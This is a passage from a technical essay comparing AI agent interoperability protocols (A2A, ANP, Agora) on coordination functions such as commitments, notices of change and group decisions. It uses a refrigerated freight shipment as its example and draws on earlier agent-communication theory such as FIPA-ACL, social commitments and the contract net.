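The white paper takes the idea from Agora, an earlier meta-protocol. Marro, La Malfa and colleagues designed Agora around a conflict between three aims, which they call the Agent Communication Trilemma in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (2024). Versatility means that agents can exchange many kinds of messages, efficiency means that they use little computing power and network capacity, and portability means that developers can support the protocol with little work.

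Open Banking, a standard for sharing bank data, is portable because it has a small set of familiar concepts, but agents can use it only to discuss banking. The Semantic Web, an older project to give web data machine-readable meanings, allows statements about almost anything, but developers have to program their agents to handle each vocabulary. Any two language models can communicate in ordinary language without extra programming, but each message requires a model call and may be ambiguous.

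*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) calls the three aims inherently incompatible. This claim is stronger than the evidence supports, because Marro and colleagues argue from examples and don't prove it. Cheaper models also reduce the conflict by lowering the cost of using ordinary language, although its ambiguity remains.

In Agora, agents use established protocols for the most common exchanges, structured data handled by model-written code for less common ones, and ordinary language for rare requests or when the code fails. A plain-text "protocol document" describes each format. The document's identifier is a hash of its text, so nobody has to assign names centrally, and any change to the text produces a different identifier. A message contains this hash, the content and at least one address from which the recipient can download the document. Two agents that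 have never interacted can therefore use a format that other agents worked out earlier.

Marro and colleagues first tried this with a Llama 3 agent that managed bookings for guided tours in London and a GPT-4o agent that supplied weather forecasts. The agents began in ordinary language and then agreed on a format. The tour agent would send a location and a date, and the weather agent would return the temperature in degrees Celsius, the precipitation in millimetres and one of four weather conditions. Both agents then wrote code to handle this format.

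The negotiation and coding cost $0.043 in model fees, while an exchange in ordinary language cost $0.020 on average. If running the finished code costs almost nothing, the preparation saves money by the third exchange, when the total for ordinary language would reach $0.060. A tour company that checks the weather daily would recover the cost within days, but a food company that books a single truck from a carrier would not.

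In a larger trial, 85 assistants and 15 service agents, running on three models, handled 1,000 requests such as booking a hotel room or ordering food. Using ordinary language cost $36.23 in total, while using Agora cost $7.67, a little over a fifth as much. The agents had many chances to reuse a format because so many requests went to so few services, so a network of mostly one-off dealings would save less.

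### Descriptions and discovery

Each ANP agent publishes a description document, which serves much the same purpose as an Agent Card. It gives the agent's name, owner, abilities, interfaces and security requirements. The white paper specifies JSON-LD for this document, a form of JSON whose terms can link to published definitions. If the carrier and the assistant use the same published term for a minimum temperature, neither has to guess what the other means. If they use different vocabularies, the links show that the terms differ but don't translate between them.

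The description can list both structured interfaces, which accept fixed inputs, and natural-language interfaces. Under the W3C draft, clients should use a structured interface where it can do the job and natural language where it can't.

Interaction under the draft is more like browsing than delegation. A client starts from the description, follows links to more data, decides on its own computer what to do and then calls an interface. In the A2A example, the assistant told the carrier its limit was 2,400 euros. With ANP, the assistant could download the carrier's prices, compare them privately and send only a booking. This works only if the carrier publishes its prices, which it may not want competitors to see. The project's Python library already lets a client read a description and call the interfaces it lists.

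A client that knows the carrier's domain can request `/.well-known/agent-descriptions`, which returns a list of the domain's public agents with a link to each description. Long lists are split across pages. Clients that don't know the domain can use ANP search services. To register with a search service, the carrier's agent reads the service's description to learn how, then submits its address, and the service fetches and indexes the carrier's description. Each service defines its own registration interface, so the carrier may have to support several interfaces.

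The W3C group leaned towards the fixed address as its main method in October 2025, according to Chang. By July 2026 it was recommending separate treatment for clients that have no address to start from. It looked at Passpoint, a Wi-Fi system that lets a phone learn about a network before connecting to it, as a possible model.

### Separating human from agent approval

An agent with a single key can sign a bank transfer the same way it signs a request for opening hours. Chang and colleagues therefore propose a separate entry in the DID document, `humanAuthorization`, for a key that the agent may use only after a person has approved the action. The agent would sign low-risk requests with its ordinary key. For a payment or the release of private data, the person would first have to confirm, for example with a fingerprint or password.

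A carrier that required this signature for a 2,310-euro booking would have better evidence of approval than an assistant's message that "my manager agrees". The strength of that evidence depends on how well the key is protected. The white paper tells developers to store the key separately and log its use, but a carrier has no obvious way to check that they did. The signature also doesn't establish that this manager may spend the company's money.

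The W3C group has also discussed human approval. According to Chang, a proposal for both automated and human-authenticated signatures was presented in December 2025. The example DID document in the June 2026 draft had an ordinary authentication key and no `humanAuthorization` entry.

### A2A and ANP compared

| | A2A 1.0 | ANP |
|---|---|---|
| Client's identity | a credential obtained beforehand | a signature, checked against the client's DID document |
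| Discovery | a card at a fixed address, or a catalogue | a list of agents at a fixed address, or a search service |
| Message format | a fixed outer structure with free content | any interface the agent describes, or a newly negotiated format |
| Progress of the work | tasks with defined states | left to the application |
| Encryption | between connected machines | also end to end, in the messaging protocol |

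ANP's approach to identity helps most at first contact. A carrier that requires a signed contract gains less, because it can issue a login when the contract is signed. Chapman (2026) argues in *End-to-End Encryption and Purpose-Bound Governance for Agent-to-Agent Messaging* that existing agent-to-agent protocols encrypt each connection but not the message itself. This criticism applies more to A2A than to ANP's newer messaging protocol.

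A2A and ANP differ less in adaptability than it first appears, because A2A agents can still improvise inside a message, as the carrier did when it asked about the temperature, even though clients can choose only from published options. ANP's negotiation would turn that kind of exchange into tested code that takes few resources to repeat, which would be useful to a company that books trucks every day.

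A2A has the advantage once work is under way, because its client can read from a standard field that a task has failed or needs input. Two ANP agents have to agree on such labels themselves or take them from another standard. A company could combine the two protocols by finding a carrier through ANP and booking over A2A.

### Will agents organise themselves?

Chang and colleagues list self-organisation as one of four trends they expect on the web of agents, but they offer no experiment to support it. The closest evidence is Agora's trial with 100 agents, in which a restaurant agent asked a delivery service for a driver, and the delivery service checked with a traffic agent before accepting. None of these agents knew the whole chain of requests, and Marro and colleagues describe the network as self-organising.

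But the researchers had decided which services would depend on which and set up the links between agents by hand. The agents developed only the message formats themselves. The taxi agent, for example, already knew which server supplied traffic data and only had to work out how to communicate with it. The restaurant and the delivery service also had no owners with competing interests to satisfy.

Suppose the assistant negotiates one format with the carrier and another with the warehouse, and in both, every field has a clear meaning and every message passes its tests. The carrier offers a truck at 08:30, but the warehouse offers a loading slot at 11:00, so the truck would arrive two and a half hours early. One of them has to change its time, and the formats don't determine which.

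Agents could in principle negotiate rules for this too. A protocol document is plain text, so it could specify that both bookings stay provisional for 30 minutes and become final only when the assistant confirms the pair. This is probably the best case for the white paper's prediction, and current models could well draft such a rule. However, ANP's procedure is for two agents at a time, so the assistant would have to negotiate matching rules with the carrier and the warehouse separately. Joint testing could show that the carrier's code records a provisional booking correctly, but not that the carrier will keep the truck free when a better-paying customer calls. The carrier needs a reason to do that, such as a penalty or a reputation to protect, and its agent needs the authority to accept those terms.

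W3C's *AI Agent Protocol Community Group* plans to cover negotiating roles and setting up or dissolving collaborations, but its June draft had no procedure for either.

*Framework for AI Agent Networks* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2025) goes a little further. Contributors from the ANP community, three Chinese telecoms operators and Huawei submitted it as a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. In the framework, a coordinator agent splits a job into an ordered chain of tasks and sends each to an execution agent, which tracks the task's state and reports back. The stated purpose of a task is to let agents agree on "what to do", but in practice the coordinator decides and the others carry out their parts. The framework has no procedure for an agent to dispute its part, or for the group to make a new plan when a step fails. It covers only agents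 registered within one operator's network, where the operator can impose common rules, and leaves cooperation between separate networks for future research. The draft expired in April 2026.

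## What the specifications leave undefined

A2A usually provides enough for a booking between one client and one agent. Gaps appear when several agents depend on one another's results.

### A shipment with three agents

Suppose the food company sends its next load of yoghurt from Rotterdam to Zurich. Switzerland is outside the EU's customs union, so the assistant needs a customs broker as well as a carrier. It also wants insurance, since the load could spoil on the way. It opens one A2A task with each company's agent:

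- The carrier's agent books a truck that leaves Rotterdam at 08:30 on 14 December.
- The broker's agent books a customs slot at the Swiss border for 07:00 on 15 December.
- The insurer's agent sells a policy against spoilage, valid for a truck that leaves before noon on 14 December.

All three tasks reach `COMPLETED`, each with a correct document attached. On 13 December the customs office postpones the slot by a day. The broker's agent accepts the new time and opens a task asking the carrier's agent to send the truck a day later, so that the yoghurt doesn't wait at the border. The carrier's agent agrees, and this task reaches `COMPLETED` too. The truck leaves on 15 December, its cooling unit breaks down near Strasbourg, and the yoghurt spoils. The policy doesn't cover a departure on that date, so the insurer doesn't pay.

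No agent broke an A2A rule or gave a false answer, and anyone who looked up the four tasks would have found them all listed as successful. One of the open questions about A2A in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) is how to diagnose a coordination failure "when task state alone is insufficient".

A single message to the insurer's agent and the assistant could have prevented the loss. It might have contained this data, with times in universal time, an hour behind Rotterdam:

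```json
{
  "whatChanged": "departure of truck RT-5533",
  "old": "2026-12-14T07:30:00Z",
  "new": "2026-12-15T07:30:00Z",
  "whatDependsOnIt": ["policy SP-310"],
  "replyBy": "2026-12-14T16:00:00Z",
  "ifNoReply": "the truck does not leave"
}
```

An A2A message can contain this object, but its field names are invented, and A2A has no standard equivalents. The closest field to `whatDependsOnIt` is `referenceTaskIds`, a list of earlier tasks that a message refers to "for additional context". This list can't express that a policy is valid only while a departure time stays the same. A2A's timestamps record when a task's status changed, so they can't set a deadline for a reply. A2A also has no field for what happens if nobody replies.

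The companies also lack a common identifier for the shipment. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, explains in its documentation that each A2A server generates its own context and task identifiers, so a program that passes work between servers must track which identifiers belong together. The assistant could propose the same context identifier to all three agents, but they may reject it. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* advises clients against proposing one unless they know how the server will handle it.

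A more serious problem is that no agent was able to send the message. The carrier's agent had never dealt with the insurer and had no information about the policy. The assistant had information about all three bookings, but not about the change. The broker's agent could not report the change through its original task, because a finished task accepts no further messages and the agent only has to keep a client's webhook settings until the task is complete. It could have opened a new task with the assistant only if the assistant also ran as an A2A server with its own Agent Card.

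A2A's documentation suggests a different arrangement, in which the assistant would have stayed in charge. In the example in *Life of a Task*, a client books a flight to Helsinki, a hotel and a snowmobile trip that depend on the flight, and a spa reservation that depends on the hotel. The client creates each task once the task it depends on is complete. It also tracks which version of a document is current. The guide leaves that record out of the protocol because the client decides which version is acceptable. If the assistant had told the broker and the carrier to send every change through it, it could have compared the new departure time with the policy. This works as long as one client receives every change and has the authority to act on it. The shipment failed because two of the remote agents dealt with each other directly, as their human counterparts often would.

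Each A2A task has one party that requests it and another that performs it, and A2A has no object for an outcome that two parties settle as equals. *MPAC* (2026), which proposes a protocol for agents with different principals, calls A2A "single-principal by design". This overstates the problem, because the carrier's agent works for the carrier even while it performs a task for the food company.

ANP would not have helped much either. Any two of the agents could have used it to agree on a format for notices of change. According to *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026), a study of protocol risks, the application protocol they chose or their own deployment would then have determined how they matched replies to requests and what state they kept. The carrier and the insurer would still have had no reason to contact each other.

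*From Conversations to Commitments* (2026), a design study of agents that act for different organisations, describes this kind of failure in general terms. A successful compliance check does not by itself show which version of an offer the agent checked, so every task can succeed even though the checks do not support the resulting deal. In the shipment, the insurer's agent had correctly assessed a departure time that no longer applied.

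### Eleven functions of joint work

According to the Agentic AI Foundation, A2A standardises four objects: the Agent Card, the task, the message and the artifact. None of them represents a plan, an agreement or a group of agents. The table below compares A2A and ANP against eleven functions that agents commonly need to work together.

"Absent" means the specification has no field or procedure for the function, and "partly" means it covers only some of the function. The last column gives the minimum needed to fill the gap. Free text is enough when one agent can explain what it wants in ordinary language and the other agent's model can act on it. Agents need an extension, or in ANP an agreed application protocol, when several companies' software has to handle the same information in the same way.

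| Function | A2A 1.0 | ANP | What would fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a task | absent | absent | free text: the client's model divides the job and sends out the parts |
| Choosing partners | partly: cards list skills | partly: descriptions and search services | free text: the client asks several agents for a price |
| Allocating work | partly: an agent can reject a task | partly: an agent can refuse a request | free text for a single job, an extension for comparing bids automatically |
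| Commitment | absent | absent | an extension with fields for offers, deadlines and penalties |
| Shared state | partly: a history between one client and one agent | absent | an extension, and somewhere to keep the common record |
| Ordering | partly: a message can refer to earlier tasks | absent | free text if one client controls the sequence, otherwise an extension |
| Conflict resolution | absent | absent | free text if the parties can agree, an extension for rules on who decides |
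| Replanning | partly: a new task can follow up a finished one | partly: agents can renegotiate a message format | an extension for notifying everyone who depends on the change |
| Checking results | partly: an agent reports its own success or failure | partly: agents jointly test their code, but not the work | free text: the client checks the output and asks for corrections |
| Ending the joint task | partly: each task ends separately | absent | an extension with one final state for the whole job |
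| Escalation to a person | partly: a task can wait for input or approval | partly: the white paper proposes a key for human approval | free text for the question, an extension for rules on when to ask |

Free text works best for functions that a single client can perform with its own model, such as splitting a task or checking a result. Commitments are harder to handle this way. The carrier's agent can write "we will hold the truck until 17:00", and the assistant's model will interpret it correctly, but the carrier's booking system won't hold the truck unless somebody has connected the promise to that system.

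A2A's documentation forbids extensions from adding values to the standard list of task states, even though it lists new task states among the things an extension can add. An extension for provisional bookings would therefore have to keep the task in a standard state such as `WORKING` and mark the booking as provisional in the metadata. A client without the extension would recognise only `WORKING`.

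Designers sometimes assign these functions to A2A anyway. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a reference model for company systems, uses A2A for negotiation, conflict resolution and consensus-seeking, but acknowledges that the specification does not define them "as such". Two companies could both follow this model and still choose incompatible ways of resolving a conflict.

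### Can agents make decisions as a group?

Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, made a similar comparison in June 2026 with a different question in mind. They wanted to know whether a community of agents could use the existing protocols to make collective decisions under agreed rules. Drawing on organisational theory, research on multi-agent systems and corporate standards, they derived six requirements:

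- Membership: the protocol has procedures for admitting and removing participants and giving them roles.
- Deliberation: agents can make claims, challenge them and respond in a structured way.
- Voting: the protocol combines the agents' preferences, with a quorum and rounds.
- Dissent preservation: the final decision includes minority positions.
- Human escalation: the protocol defines when and how a decision goes to a person.
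- Audit: a tamper-evident log allows someone to reconstruct how the group decided.

A protocol gets two points for each requirement its specification fully meets, one for each it partly meets, and zero for each it doesn't address, for a maximum of 12. Kang and Diponegoro count only what the specification defines, not what developers could build on top of it.

| Protocol | Requirements partly met | Score out of 12 |
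|---|---|---|
| MCP | audit | 1 |
| A2A 1.0.1 | membership | 1 |
| ACP | membership, deliberation | 2 |
| ANP | none | 0 |
| ERC-8004 (a draft standard for agent registries on the Ethereum blockchain) | membership, audit | 2 |

No protocol fully meets any requirement. Kang and Diponegoro illustrate this with five agents that have to decide whether a system design complies with a company's rules. A security reviewer challenges a claim that lacks evidence, the agents cast sealed votes, and the decision goes to a vice-president if average confidence falls below 0.6. A2A could deliver all the agents' messages, but it has no rules for counting the votes or checking that the reviewer was entitled to vote.

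Some of the scores look too low. Kang and Diponegoro give A2A zero for human escalation, arguing that it can only send a task to an agent that happens to have a person behind it. This overlooks the `AUTH_REQUIRED` state, which signals that a task needs authorisation. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* gives human approval before a destructive action as an example of such authorisation. A2A provides a mechanism but doesn't define when an agent must use it, which fits Kang and Diponegoro's definition of partial support. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* treats human escalation as part of the service contract between A2A agents. `INPUT_REQUIRED` is weaker evidence, since another agent can supply the missing input.

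The audit scores are inconsistent. Neither MCP nor A2A has a tamper-evident log, but MCP gets a point because its sessions keep state and its tool calls return structured results. A2A gets no point, even though its tasks have timestamped statuses, a history and outputs, and nobody can reopen them once they finish. The two protocols should get the same score.

Kang and Diponegoro treat ANP as a routing protocol, which describes only a small part of it. ACP gets a point for deliberation because its agents can propose, accept, reject and counter. Chang and colleagues' negotiation procedure follows the same pattern, so ANP arguably deserves a point too, although its agents negotiate message formats rather than decisions. The white paper's separate key for human approval could justify another point, but the June 2026 W3C draft did not include it. ACP's point is also questionable, because *Externalization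 in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agent design, describes ACP as suitable where compatibility with existing services "matters more than rich negotiation".

With these corrections, A2A would score 3 and rank first, while ANP would score at most 2. The ranking therefore depends heavily on borderline judgements, and Kang and Diponegoro acknowledge that partial scores involve judgement. Their finding that no protocol has a way to vote or preserve dissent is much more secure.

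The scores also don't measure how well a protocol would handle the shipment. The carrier, the broker and the insurer needed binding commitments and notices of change, neither of which is among the six requirements. They had no reason to vote. Kang and Diponegoro assume the protocols already provide coordination, by which they mean identity, discovery, messaging and similar functions. Their study is more relevant to a bank whose agents must jointly decide whether to modify its production systems.

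Kang and Diponegoro conclude that governance is a missing layer of architecture rather than a missing feature. However, they accept that all six requirements could in theory become A2A extensions, and note that nobody had proposed any. They write that version 1.0.1 introduced extensions in May 2026, but A2A's documentation already described them in July 2025, so developers had had almost a year to write one for governance. The lack of one may mean that governance fits badly into extensions, or that few companies wanted groups of agents to vote. One of A2A's example extensions does introduce "Autonomous Squads" of agents, but mainly to route requests.

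### Do agents understand each other's messages?

*Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether protocols help agents understand messages in the same way. Its example is a request to book a flight to Springfield. A human travel agent would ask whether the customer means Illinois or Massachusetts, but a protocol may deliver the request perfectly without resolving the ambiguity.

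The paper compares 18 protocols on nine dimensions, three for each of three layers. Security, streaming and transport belong to the communication layer. Message schemas, errors and task lifecycles make up the syntactic layer, while the semantic layer is about whether agents can ask for clarification, share context and verify each step. The paper rates each protocol's support for each dimension as explicit, partial or little, based mainly on the protocol's specification rather than on tests of running agents.

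| Dimension | A2A | ANP |
|---|---|---|
| Transport, security, schemas | explicit | explicit |
| Streaming, lifecycles, errors | explicit | partial |
| Clarification | explicit | little or none |
| Shared context | explicit | explicit |
| Verification | partial | explicit |

Most of the 18 protocols are strong in the first two layers and weak in the semantic one. A2A is among the best, but scores only 1 out of 12 for governance. These results are compatible because a protocol can help two agents clear up a misunderstanding without helping five agents reach a decision.

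But some of the semantic marks are generous. Early in the paper, Yuan and colleagues include A2A among the protocols that don't specify how agents should resolve ambiguity. Later they give it full marks for clarification, using the Springfield request as an example. Both statements are partly true, because `INPUT_REQUIRED` gives an agent a standard way to ask which Springfield the client means, but the agent's model still has to detect that there are two.

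ANP's mark for verification is harder to defend. Yuan and colleagues define verification as checking that each step is permitted and correct, including any conditions that must hold before it. Most of their evidence for ANP concerns identity. Signatures and linked documents connect an agent to the services it claims to offer. The food company could use these to confirm who sold the policy, but not whether the policy still applied after the truck's departure time changed. Yuan and colleagues also conclude that ANP leaves the semantics of multi-agent coordination "largely undefined", which seems a fairer assessment.

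Every agent in the example understood every message it received, so better clarification would not have saved the yoghurt, but verification in the full sense might have. If the policy had included its latest departure time as a condition software could check, and the carrier had received a copy, the carrier's system could have stopped the truck from leaving without cover. Yuan and colleagues warn that when protocols lack such mechanisms, developers build them into prompts, wrappers and task-specific adapters, which are hard to maintain and often incompatible with each other.

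### The case for a narrow protocol

The designers of both protocols deliberately left much of this out. The A2A specification lists simplicity as its first guiding principle, and Chang and colleagues aimed to keep ANP's core small and stable.

One argument for a narrow specification is that developers adopt simple protocols more readily. KQML and FIPA-ACL, two agent languages that predate language models, let agents express beliefs, intentions and commitments in formal terms. According to Yuan and colleagues, these languages depended on hand-built vocabularies and were often too rigid for open-ended use. A2A requires much less, and more than 150 organisations supported it within a year, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). Even a narrow protocol has benefits. *Externalization in LLM Agents* says A2A makes delegation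 structured, so developers no longer have to embed it in prompts or in one framework's code.

This is a strong argument against requiring every agent to support bids, votes and penalties, since an agent that only reports the weather needs none of them. It is weaker evidence that A2A succeeded because it was narrow. A2A also had the backing of Google and several of its largest competitors, and IBM's ACP, which was lightweight too, merged into A2A within months. The argument also doesn't count against an optional coordination standard, which developers of simple agents could ignore.

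Another argument is that different industries need different kinds of coordination. Google's *A2A Extensions* presents an extension by Twilio, a communications company, as a classic example of functionality for one domain. The extension reports how quickly an agent responds, because a delay of a fraction of a second matters much more in a phone call than in a truck booking. AP2, a protocol for payments by agents, also has an A2A extension, with its own terms for a purchase. A buyer's request can include an expiry time and a requirement that the goods be refundable. The merchant's agent must have all the information that could change the price, such as the shipping address, before it produces the final shopping cart.

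A small common vocabulary for expiry, dependency and change could serve many industries, with each industry defining its own terms for details such as temperatures and refunds. A single vocabulary covering all of freight, insurance, medicine and shopping would be hard to write and harder to keep up to date. AP2 shows that agents can exchange commitments in standard fields, and some of its concepts are useful well beyond shopping. An insurer's quote expires, and so does a carrier's offer to hold a truck. The shipment depended on similarly general facts, namely that one booking relied on another and that the other had changed.

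The strongest argument is that capable models can work out the rest in ordinary language. A2A allows for this, and *A2A protocol*, a post on Google's developer forum about tasks and messages, recommends a simple exchange of messages while a user is still working out what they want. A good model from late 2026 could write a clear notice about the changed departure, propose a deadline and explain the consequences without the fields in the example. It might also ask the broker whether anything else depended on the customs slot. Models will probably prevent many coordination failures in this way, including some that no standard would have covered.

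Language models can express an agreement in plain English, which makes a standard vocabulary less important, but they can't supply information an agent never received. Suppose a broker's agent asks a carrier's agent for a later departure. The two agents can agree to it without establishing whether the broker was entitled to ask. The carrier's agent also can't notify an insurer unless someone has told it about the policy. If the agreement exists only in A2A messages, it may be missing from the task's history when the companies later disagree about it.

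Finally, extensions let developers add what they need without waiting for the core protocol to change. The A2A project hosts some of them, which its *Extension and Protocol Binding Governance* classes as experimental or official. Lukasz's *Using A2A Extensions for Injecting Session State into ADK Agents exposed as A2A servers* describes a customer whose agents worked until the team deployed them as separate A2A servers, which made it hard to share state. An extension that passes the session's state to the agents solved the problem.

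A2A's design doesn't prevent better coordination for most of the functions in the table. But that customer controlled all the agents and could install the extension on each one. A notice of change for freight would need support from carriers, customs brokers and insurers, who have different trade associations and software suppliers. An insurer that works with hundreds of carriers has little reason to adopt an extension written by one carrier, at least until enough of its customers ask for it.

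## What the theory of agent coordination already offers

Researchers designed ways for agents to bid for work, make promises and report failures long before language models existed. The best-known bidding method dates from 1980, and by the late 1990s the literature covered most of the functions that A2A and ANP leave undefined. But the agents in that literature usually belonged to one organisation or shared a goal, and many of the methods depend on this.

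### Messages with a declared purpose

The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that people do things by speaking. Someone who says "I promise to send a truck" has made a promise as well as a statement. Agent communication languages apply this idea by giving every message a type. A message with the content "truck RT-5533 leaves at 08:30" can be typed as information, a request or a promise, and the receiving software can tell which it is without interpreting any prose. In A2A, the receiving agent's model has to infer this from the text.

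KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, came out of a US defence research programme that began in the late 1980s. An agent using KQML sends a `tell` message to report something from its own store of knowledge, and a query to request something from the receiver's. Projects interpreted the message types differently, so KQML split into dialects.

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a non-profit association of companies and universities, tried to prevent this with precise definitions. FIPA (2002) defined 22 message types for its language, FIPA-ACL, including ones for proposing, accepting, refusing and reporting a failure. In one example, an agent sends a `cfp` (call for proposals) to ask another agent's price for 50 boxes of plums, provided the price is below 10.

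FIPA defines each type by what the sender believes and intends. When agent i informs agent j of some fact φ, the definition is:

```
⟨i, inform(j, φ)⟩
  precondition:     Bi φ  ∧  ¬Bi (Bifj φ ∨ Uifj φ)
  intended effect:  Bj φ
```

B stands for "believes". Bifj φ means that j already believes either φ or its opposite, and Uifj φ means that j thinks one of them is more likely but isn't sure. So i may inform j of something only if i believes it and doesn't think that j already has a view. The aim is for j to believe it too, though FIPA accepts that this depends on how much j trusts i.

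The sender therefore has to be sincere. FIPA acknowledges in a footnote that an agent might not want to be, for example to protect confidential information, but treats such cases as "beyond the current scope of this specification". Yet in ordinary bargaining, a carrier might give 2,550 euros as its lowest price when it would accept 2,400.

### Public commitments

An outsider cannot check whether an agent has met a definition of this kind. Singh (1999) makes this objection in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* and adds that even full knowledge of an agent's design would not settle what it believes. If a carrier's agent gives a false departure time, nobody can tell whether it broke FIPA's rule or made an honest mistake. The problem is worse for opaque agents, because their design is hidden too.

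Singh proposes defining messages by the public commitments they create. At an auction, a raised hand counts as a bid whatever the person intended. Similarly, when agent x informs agent y that p is true, x becomes committed to y that p is true, which Singh writes as C(x, y, p). If x promises p, it becomes committed to p coming about. Anyone who can see the messages can keep a list of these commitments and compare it with what happens.

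Under Singh's definitions, an agent that makes a request also commits itself, before the whole group, to the claim that the receiver has agreed to accept requests from it. In the Zurich shipment, the broker's agent asked the carrier's agent to send the truck a day later. Under these definitions, the broker would have been claiming a right to change the departure, and the assistant could have challenged that claim if it had seen the message.

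Later work added conditions. Meneguzzi, Telang and Singh (2013), in *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning*, write a commitment as C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent). The debtor owes the creditor the consequent if the antecedent holds. For the truck to Lyon, the carrier might offer:

```
C(carrier, food company,
  deposit of 500 euros paid by 17:00 on 10 December,
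  truck at the Rotterdam warehouse by 10:00 on 14 December)
```

The offer creates a conditional commitment on 7 December. If no deposit arrives in time, the commitment expires. If the carrier withdraws the offer before then, or the food company releases the carrier from it, the commitment is terminated and nobody has broken a promise. Suppose the company pays on 9 December. The commitment is now "detached", meaning the carrier owes the truck unconditionally. If the truck arrives at 08:30 on 14 December, the commitment is satisfied. If the carrier instead cancels on 12 December because another customer will pay more, the commitment is violated.

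This version has a gap, because a detached commitment is violated only when the debtor cancels it. If the truck never turned up, the two companies would need a further rule that a missed deadline counts as cancellation.

The deposit itself reduces the need for trust. Meneguzzi and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for a merchant who will not deliver goods without some payment first. The customer pays part of the price, the merchant delivers, and the customer pays the rest, so neither side risks the whole sum.

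Commitments also provide a better test of when a job is finished. Yolum and Singh (2002), in *Flexible Protocol Specification and Execution*, count an interaction as complete only when no unconditional commitment remains open. The steps can come in any sensible order, so a merchant may send goods before the customer has accepted a quote, which a protocol with a fixed message sequence would reject. By this test, the Lyon booking was not complete when its A2A task reached `COMPLETED` on 7 December, because the carrier still owed a truck.

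Yolum and Singh define six operations on a commitment: create, discharge, cancel, release, assign (which changes the creditor) and delegate (which changes the debtor). In the 2002 paper, when a carrier delegates a job to a subcontractor, the subcontractor becomes the only debtor. But in his later teaching slides, *Service-Oriented Computing* (2019), Singh keeps the original debtor ultimately responsible. A food company that has never heard of the subcontractor would want the later version, and an A2A extension for commitments would have to state which version applied.

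The theory of public commitments assumes less about the agents' characters than the other theories do. Even if an agent is selfish or dishonest, others can still establish that it broke a promise. They need evidence of the relevant events, such as a record from the warehouse gate, and someone to rule on disputes. Singh suggests the group itself or a leader, possibly an elected one, for this role. Three companies working together on a single shipment have no such leader unless they name an arbitrator in advance.

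### Bidding for work

In the contract net, an agent with a task to assign invites other agents to bid for it. Smith tested the idea in *The Contract Net Protocol* (1980), using a simulated network that tracked vehicle traffic. Some computers had processing power but no sensors. They announced a task, nearby computers with sensors replied with their positions and equipment, and the announcers selected a set of these that covered their area.

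Smith calls the agent with the task the manager and the agents that might do it contractors. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The manager announces the task. The announcement states who may bid, briefly describes the work, lists what a bid must contain and sets a deadline.
2. Each contractor checks whether it is eligible and ranks the task against others it has seen.
3. A contractor that is free bids on the task it ranks highest. Bids are binding.
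4. The manager ranks the bids as they arrive. It can award the contract as soon as a bid is good enough, or wait for the deadline. If no bid is acceptable, it can announce the task again.
5. The winner receives an award with the details it needs. The losers receive nothing.
6. The winner does the work and sends a report. It can also split the task and become the manager for the parts.
7. If the winner fails, the manager announces the task again.

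Suppose the food company's assistant announces the Lyon job to five carriers. Bidders must have a refrigerated truck and state a price and a collection time. The assistant will accept the lowest bid of up to 2,400 euros with collection before 10:00.

| Carrier | Price (euros) | Collection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,310 | 08:30 | acceptable |
| B | 2,180 | 09:30 | wins |
| C | no bid | – | has no refrigerated truck |
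| D | 2,450 | 07:00 | over the limit |
| E | 2,240 | 09:00 | acceptable |

The job takes five announcements, four bids, one award and one final report, or 11 messages. A job with n carriers and b bids needs n + b + 2 messages, so the traffic grows in proportion to the number of carriers. If B's truck breaks down before collection, the assistant announces the job to the other four. This adds four announcements, three bids and a second award, bringing the total to 19 messages, and E wins if its truck is still free.

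Smith saved messages by not informing losing bidders. Here that would save three, but A, D and E might each keep a truck idle while they wait for a reply. Smith also let an agent have several bids open at once and queue any extra awards. A computer can process a second job a little later, but a carrier with one truck and two awards for the same morning has to break one of its commitments.

A bigger limitation appears when parts of a job depend on each other. Suppose the assistant also needs an unloading slot at a cold store in Lyon on 15 December, and each hour a truck waits costs 50 euros. Carrier B's truck arrives at 09:00 and carrier E's at 06:00. One store offers a 17:00 slot for 100 euros, and another offers a 07:00 slot for 160 euros.

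| Truck | Slot | Bids (euros) | Waiting (euros) | Total (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 17:00 | 2,280 | 400 | 2,680 |
| B | 07:00 | 2,340 | – | impossible: the truck arrives too late |
| E | 17:00 | 2,340 | 550 | 2,890 |
| E | 07:00 | 2,400 | 50 | 2,450 |

An assistant that awards each part to the lowest bidder pays 2,680 euros. The best plan costs 2,450 euros and doesn't use the lowest bid for either part. Smith recognised this limit and recommended the protocol for jobs that split into fairly independent parts.

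A manager can compare combinations instead, and a computer can easily do the arithmetic for a job of this size. Getting the information is harder. The assistant didn't ask for arrival times or waiting charges in its announcement, and the bids have to stay open until every part has an offer.

Smith's computers formed a single problem solver, so none had a reason to misstate its position or sensors. Carriers have reasons to mislead. One could bid for a job without having a truck, win it and then look for a cheaper subcontractor. The assistant could also announce a job it doesn't intend to award, just to learn the carriers' prices. Binding bids deter the carrier only if breaking one carries a penalty, so between companies the contract net must be backed by commitments or ordinary contracts.

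### What teammates owe one another

A contract net relies on the manager to notice failures, whereas theories of teamwork give every member some responsibility for the whole. In *Teamwork* (1991), Cohen and Levesque contrast ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in traffic coordinate through signs and rules but have no common purpose, while drivers in a convoy are doing something together. Tambe (1997), who developed a general model of teamwork for software agents, complained that researchers often overlook this difference.

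Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) show in *On Acting Together* why good individual intentions are not enough for acting together. In their example, driver A leads driver B, who needs help to find the way home. If A realises that A doesn't know the way either, A no longer has a reason to lead and could speed off. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A might conclude that B now knows the way and drive on.

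Their solution is a joint persistent goal. Two agents have one for some outcome p when:

- they mutually believe that p is not yet true;
- they mutually believe that both want it to become true;
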